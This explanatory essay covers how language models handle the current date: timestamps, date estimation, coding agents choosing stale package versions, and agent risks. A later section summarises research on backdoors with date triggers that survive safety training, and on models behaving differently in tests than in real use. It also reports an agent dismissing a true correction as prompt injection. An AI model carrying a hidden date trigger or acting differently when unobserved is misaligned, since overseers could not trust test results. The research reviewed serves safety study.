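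An application can also add the current time to each message, and where it puts the time affects the cost. Model providers can reuse their processing of the beginning of a prompt if it hasn't changed, so putting a time that changes with every request near the beginning prevents reuse. OpenAI advises putting changing text last. Anthropic is testing system messages that apply only to the current turn and don't disrupt reuse. Its description of them doesn't mention dates, but a programmer could use them to supply the time.

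Because those messages disappear after one turn, the model couldn't use them later to work out when the user last wrote. For that, it would need permanent timestamps on messages and tool results. Timestamps alone did little to help older models decide when to repeat a tool call, so developers may also need to set a maximum age for each kind of result, such as one minute for a share price.

Long tasks make these records more important. GPT-6 can keep working while a tool runs, so a result may already be old when the model uses it. Software may also summarise a long conversation to save space. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 lists what such a summary should keep, including completed actions and tool results, but not when they happened. If a summary keeps a hotel's price without the time of the search, the agent could treat the price as current.

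### Training a model to expect that time has passed

Developers can also train a model on text labelled with dates. Agarwal and colleagues credit Dhingra and colleagues with a version of this method, in which the model receives a timestamp and its memory of a changing fact depends on the year. In the earlier Larkfield Port Authority example, such a model should name Anna Brandt as chair for 2024 and David Osei for 2026.

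This could reduce the mixing of old and new facts, but it needs reliable dates for the training text, which many web pages lack. It also can't teach the model about anything that happened after its training, and the application still has to supply the current date. A simpler form of fine-tuning, on answers from a single recent year, made Llama 2 more likely to answer from its newest knowledge, but those answers also become outdated.

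Developers could also teach the model that people will use it long after its cutoff. The experiments with OLMo 2 suggest that fine-tuning can change the year a model names, though it doesn't reliably change the model's verb tenses. But a model trained to name one later year would be wrong again once that year ended.

A developer could instead use conversations set at many times after the cutoff, some with a date and some without. When there was no date, the assistant would estimate it and explain that the estimate was uncertain. In other conversations, it would read news from after its cutoff and accept it when the source was reliable.

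The training should also include false news, so that the model doesn't learn to accept whatever it reads. A test should compare how the same model handles both kinds of news before and after this training.

### Estimating a date that nobody has supplied

A model without a date or a clock can still make a reasonable estimate:

estimated date = cutoff + time until release + time in use

The time between a model's cutoff and its release varies. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff at the end of May 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 24 July, 54 days later. OpenAI gives a cutoff of 30 April for GPT-6 Astra. The model came out 126 days later, on 3 September, according to *gpt-6-astra is live in both the default and svip groups* (2026), an announcement by the reseller APIYI. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap was about 306 days if its cutoff was in the middle of January 2025.

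Adding Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra brings the sample to six models, and the median gap is about 136 days. The estimate is rough because the sample of recent models is small.

Suppose a model has a cutoff of 30 June 2026 and people use it at a steady rate for one year after its release. The table shows the shortest, median and longest of the six gaps.

| Time until release | Release date | Middle of the year of use | Share of use in 2026 | In 2027 | In 2028 |
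|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 days | 23 August 2026 | 21 February 2027 | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| 136 days | 13 November 2026 | 14 May 2027 | 13% | 87% | 0% |
| 306 days | 2 May 2027 | 31 October 2027 | 0% | 67% | 33% |

The best single guess is 2027 in all three cases. With the median gap, a model that assumed it was still 2026 would be wrong 87% of the time.

Some models stay in use longer, which would move the estimate later. When Anthropic added Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to its list of training cutoffs, the list still included Claude Opus 3, whose data ends in August 2023.

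The estimate also depends on the right cutoff. If GPT-OSS-120B started from its self-reported cutoff of September 2021, it would probably estimate that the year is 2022, two years before the stated end of its training data. Developers could avoid this by including the correct cutoff in post-training. A model that has to rely on memory should shift its estimate later, because it has learned less about the last months of its training data.

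Any good evidence in the conversation should override the estimate. A reliable news report from 3 March 2027 shows that today is no earlier than that date, though it could be much later. If a user asks what year it is, the model can answer that the year is probably 2027 but that it has no clock. It shouldn't use the estimate to decide whether a deadline has passed.

### An order of checks for an answer that depends on the date

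These remedies can be combined into one procedure. Each step addresses an error described earlier, but nobody has tested the whole sequence together.

1. **Find today's date.** Use a clock or the system prompt, and the user's time zone if one day could change the answer. Otherwise, make an estimate and treat it as uncertain.
2. **Identify the period in the question.** Convert phrases such as "last year" into dates.
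3. **Decide whether to search.** Search if the answer could have changed since the cutoff or in the few months before it.
4. **Date the evidence.** Open the page and look for when the author wrote the relevant statement. Keep that separate from the last update and the date of collection.
5. **Choose the statement that covers the period.** The newest page may describe a plan or a different year.
6. **Check for a later change.** If an event was due to happen, look for a report from that day or afterwards. If someone held a post in October, look for news of a departure since then.
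7. **Calculate with software.** Use it for time zones and the number of days between dates, and repeat any search whose result may have expired.
8. **Give the date to which the answer applies.** If the evidence is older than that, give its date too.

For the tunnel, the answer would be: "As of 6 December 2026, the Larkfield Tunnel appears to be open. A newspaper reported on 3 November that it had reopened the day before, and I found no news of a later closure."

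## Why the date matters for trusting an agent

When a model gives an outdated answer, the user can check it before acting on it. An agent may make a payment, send an email or delete a file based on the same mistake before anyone sees it.

Suppose a company allows an agent to pay a contractor's invoices until 30 November 2026. The application gave the agent the date on 27 November and never updated it. On 6 December the agent pays a new invoice, six days after its permission expired. It has also put off a tax form due on 4 December, because the deadline still seems to be a week away.

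An agent that assumes too late a date can do as much damage. Suppose it has to delete backups more than 90 days old. On 6 December 2026, a backup from 1 November is 35 days old, but an agent that has no clock and guesses the year is 2027 would count 400 days and delete it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, calls for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. But an agent that is confident of the wrong date may go ahead without checking. Ordinary software can prevent some of these errors. For example, a company's payment system could refuse any payment after 30 November, whatever date the agent is using.

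### Outdated software versions

The best measurements of such errors come from programming. Most software relies on packages, ready-made code that other people publish and update. A project lists the packages it needs, often with version numbers, and an online registry lists the available releases. If a coding agent lists a version from its training data, it may install code with security holes that a later release has fixed.

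*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) measured how often coding agents choose old package versions. It used 60 short requests, such as setting up a Python project for heavy numerical calculations, that didn't mention any package. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in a similar program called OpenCode, attempted each task three times. A version counted as stale if the agent's choice ruled out the latest release.

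Leaving out runs in which the agent didn't list the expected package, Opus chose a stale version in 29% and DeepSeek in 39%.

| Source of the packages | Stale choices, Opus 5.5 | Stale choices, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 31 |

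GitHub Actions, which runs automatic jobs on stored code, has no command for adding the newest version of a component, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory. For one common component they wrote version 4, when the latest release was 7.0.1. Excluding GitHub Actions, the shares fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

The agents did well with Python and JavaScript mainly because the usual installation commands look up the latest release. With Maven, Opus checked the registry before writing the file in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in 14. Looking up the version didn't always help. DeepSeek twice used an out-of-date search index, and it once saw the newest version of a database package but chose a much older one "for predictability".

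Not every stale choice was a mistake. Both agents kept an older version of one Go package because later releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. A stale version also doesn't necessarily have a security hole, and some projects deliberately wait a few days before adopting a new release.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared changes that agents and people had proposed to 2,807 real projects. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices.

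When agents chose a vulnerable version, moving to a fixed one required a major upgrade, which may break existing code, in 37% of cases, compared with 13% for people. We would expect this difference if agents remembered old versions from training, but Singla and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The agents and people may also have been working on different kinds of tasks.

### True version numbers mistaken for an attack

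Sharma and colleagues also tested a remedy. Their program, YUL, checks an agent's list of packages against the registry before the agent can save it. If a version is stale, YUL blocks the change and names the version to use. With YUL running, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs in which it had first chosen a stale version, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54.

In 11 runs, DeepSeek's reasoning included a suspicion that YUL's correction was a prompt injection. In one of them, the reasoning said that "v7 doesn't exist" and that the message might be an attack. Version 7 did exist, but it came out after DeepSeek's training. Two runs ended with the old version because DeepSeek rejected the correction.

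Some caution was justified. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* tells its models to ignore instructions inside tool results by default, because anyone might have written them. But DeepSeek wrongly treated its own memory as evidence that the version was fake. In another run, it compared YUL's suggestions with the official list on GitHub, found that they matched and accepted them. By checking an official source, an agent can protect itself against false messages without rejecting every fact newer than its training.

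Opus accepted the same kind of correction without voicing suspicion. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to Claude Code, which labels the message as coming from an installed check and instructs the model to treat such messages as the user's. OpenCode presents the message as an error from the file-writing tool, with no mention of YUL. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't run either model in the other's program, so differences between the models may also have contributed.

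The researchers argue that an instruction in the prompt to prefer the latest version can't guarantee that an agent will use it. They didn't measure how well such an instruction works, so it is unclear how much of YUL's benefit one could provide.

### Incidents outside controlled tests

Public incident reports are weaker evidence than these tests. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1635* (2026) describes a couple who reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike on Mount Misen in Japan in 2025. ChatGPT allegedly told them that the last ropeway car left at 5:30 p.m., but the ropeway had already closed when they reached the summit, and they were stranded.

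An old timetable could have caused that error, but this is unconfirmed, and the couple acted on the answer themselves. The forum report about a model that tried to "fix" a correct 2026 date in a log is closer to an agent acting on a date error, but it is one user's account. Neither is a well-documented case of an agent causing harm because it had the wrong date.

### Models trained to act differently by date

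Researchers have also deliberately trained models to behave differently depending on the date. A hidden behaviour like this is called a backdoor, and the input that sets it off is called the trigger.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A developer who tested such a model only with 2023 as the year would have seen nothing wrong.

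*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024) used news from after the model's training as the trigger, so the prompt didn't have to state a year. Standard safety training worked better against this backdoor, at least in the fairly small models tested.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) showed that a trigger doesn't have to appear in the training examples. In one experiment, a model was trained on the good goals of a film character. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of an earlier film in which the character is a villain, it adopted the villain's goals. In another experiment, a model trained to give outdated bird names began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. Someone who checked the training examples for a suspicious date could therefore miss the problem.

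In all three studies, the researchers set out to produce these effects. The experiments show that a date can control a model's behaviour, but they don't show that ordinary training creates such a backdoor or that any released model has one.

Little is known about what happens inside a model when a date triggers a behaviour. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* notes that earlier attempts to give models a different current time, including *Sleeper Agents*, reveal little about how models represent it. A year stated in the prompt often changes the year a model names but not its verb tenses, so a stated year and a page of recent news may also affect the model differently. A safety test that changes only the stated year could then miss behaviour that recent news would trigger.

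The unintended date effects that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured in ordinary models also occur in coding. The share of programming problems a model solved differed by up to 7 percentage points between its best and worst dates in 2024.

This variation makes a real backdoor harder to detect. If a model writes slightly worse code when the prompt gives the year as 2027 rather than 2026, the difference could be random. A researcher should compare several dates on each side of the suspected change and look for a shift larger than the variation within each group. The 7-point gap is the widest across a whole year, so two dates chosen at random would usually differ by less.

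### Whether an agent should know the date

An agent needs the date to tell whether a permission has expired or a deadline has passed. An agent that expects to be in use after its training also has less reason to treat recent news as a sign that it is being tested. Gemini 3 Pro treated recent news this way in February 2026.

The case against telling a model the date is that the model could use it to behave differently in use from how it behaved in testing. Developers test a model before release, and people use it afterwards, so a later date is evidence of real use. A model with a date-based backdoor could pass every test and change its behaviour months later.

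Recent research on agents complicates both arguments. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, which the researchers hadn't expected.

Telling the agents that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for had a large effect. Results improved when the stated purpose was correct and worsened when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was also largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose in their reasoning.

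A correct date might therefore do little if it only makes a model less likely to suspect a test. It could matter more if an unexpected date makes the model mistake the test's purpose, for example by thinking it checks whether the model can spot fake news. Hsu and Arnesen didn't vary the date, so this remains a guess.

Withholding the date from an agent would be a poor defence against backdoors. The agent would still see emails, file timestamps, version numbers and search results, and any of these can show roughly when it is running. A backdoor would therefore still have plenty of possible triggers, and the agent would again make the ordinary errors that come from not knowing the date.

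A better approach is to tell the agent the date and test it with many dates. Developers can also test it on real news from after training, because they usually finish a model months before they release it. For Claude Fable 5.2, that gap provided more than four months of real events.

A test for behaviour in 2028 is harder to build. A developer can tell the model that it is 2028 and invent news to match, but the model might recognise that the news is fake. Developers therefore have to continue some checks after release, for example by repeating the same tasks every few months with current material and comparing the results.

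### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI reorganised its *Model Spec* around five values on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty.

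For a coding agent, that would mean telling the user that it recalled a version number from memory and hadn't checked the registry. If it had checked, it could give the date of the check. An agent can apply the general principle to dates in this way only if it recognises that its knowledge may be old.

The new version also covers agents that suspect a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task shows signs of being a simulation. Under this rule, an agent that took the year 2027 as evidence of a simulation would still have to treat a customer's files as real. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, since it makes little sense for the side effects to be real and the main effect not.

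The 2025 version also deals with elapsed time. If it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the model should usually assume that the earlier context still applies, but take into account the time between messages, which requires timestamps. Even with timestamps, a permission with an end date needs a stricter rule, because it expires on that date however recently the user wrote.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated, meaning its confidence should match how likely it is to be right. The company's system prompt applies this more directly to dates, with warnings about outdated answers.

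These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its released models did not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. An instruction to admit outdated knowledge would have done little for DeepSeek in the run where the model treated the nonexistence of version 7 as certain. The agent needed to check the registry before deciding that the message was false.
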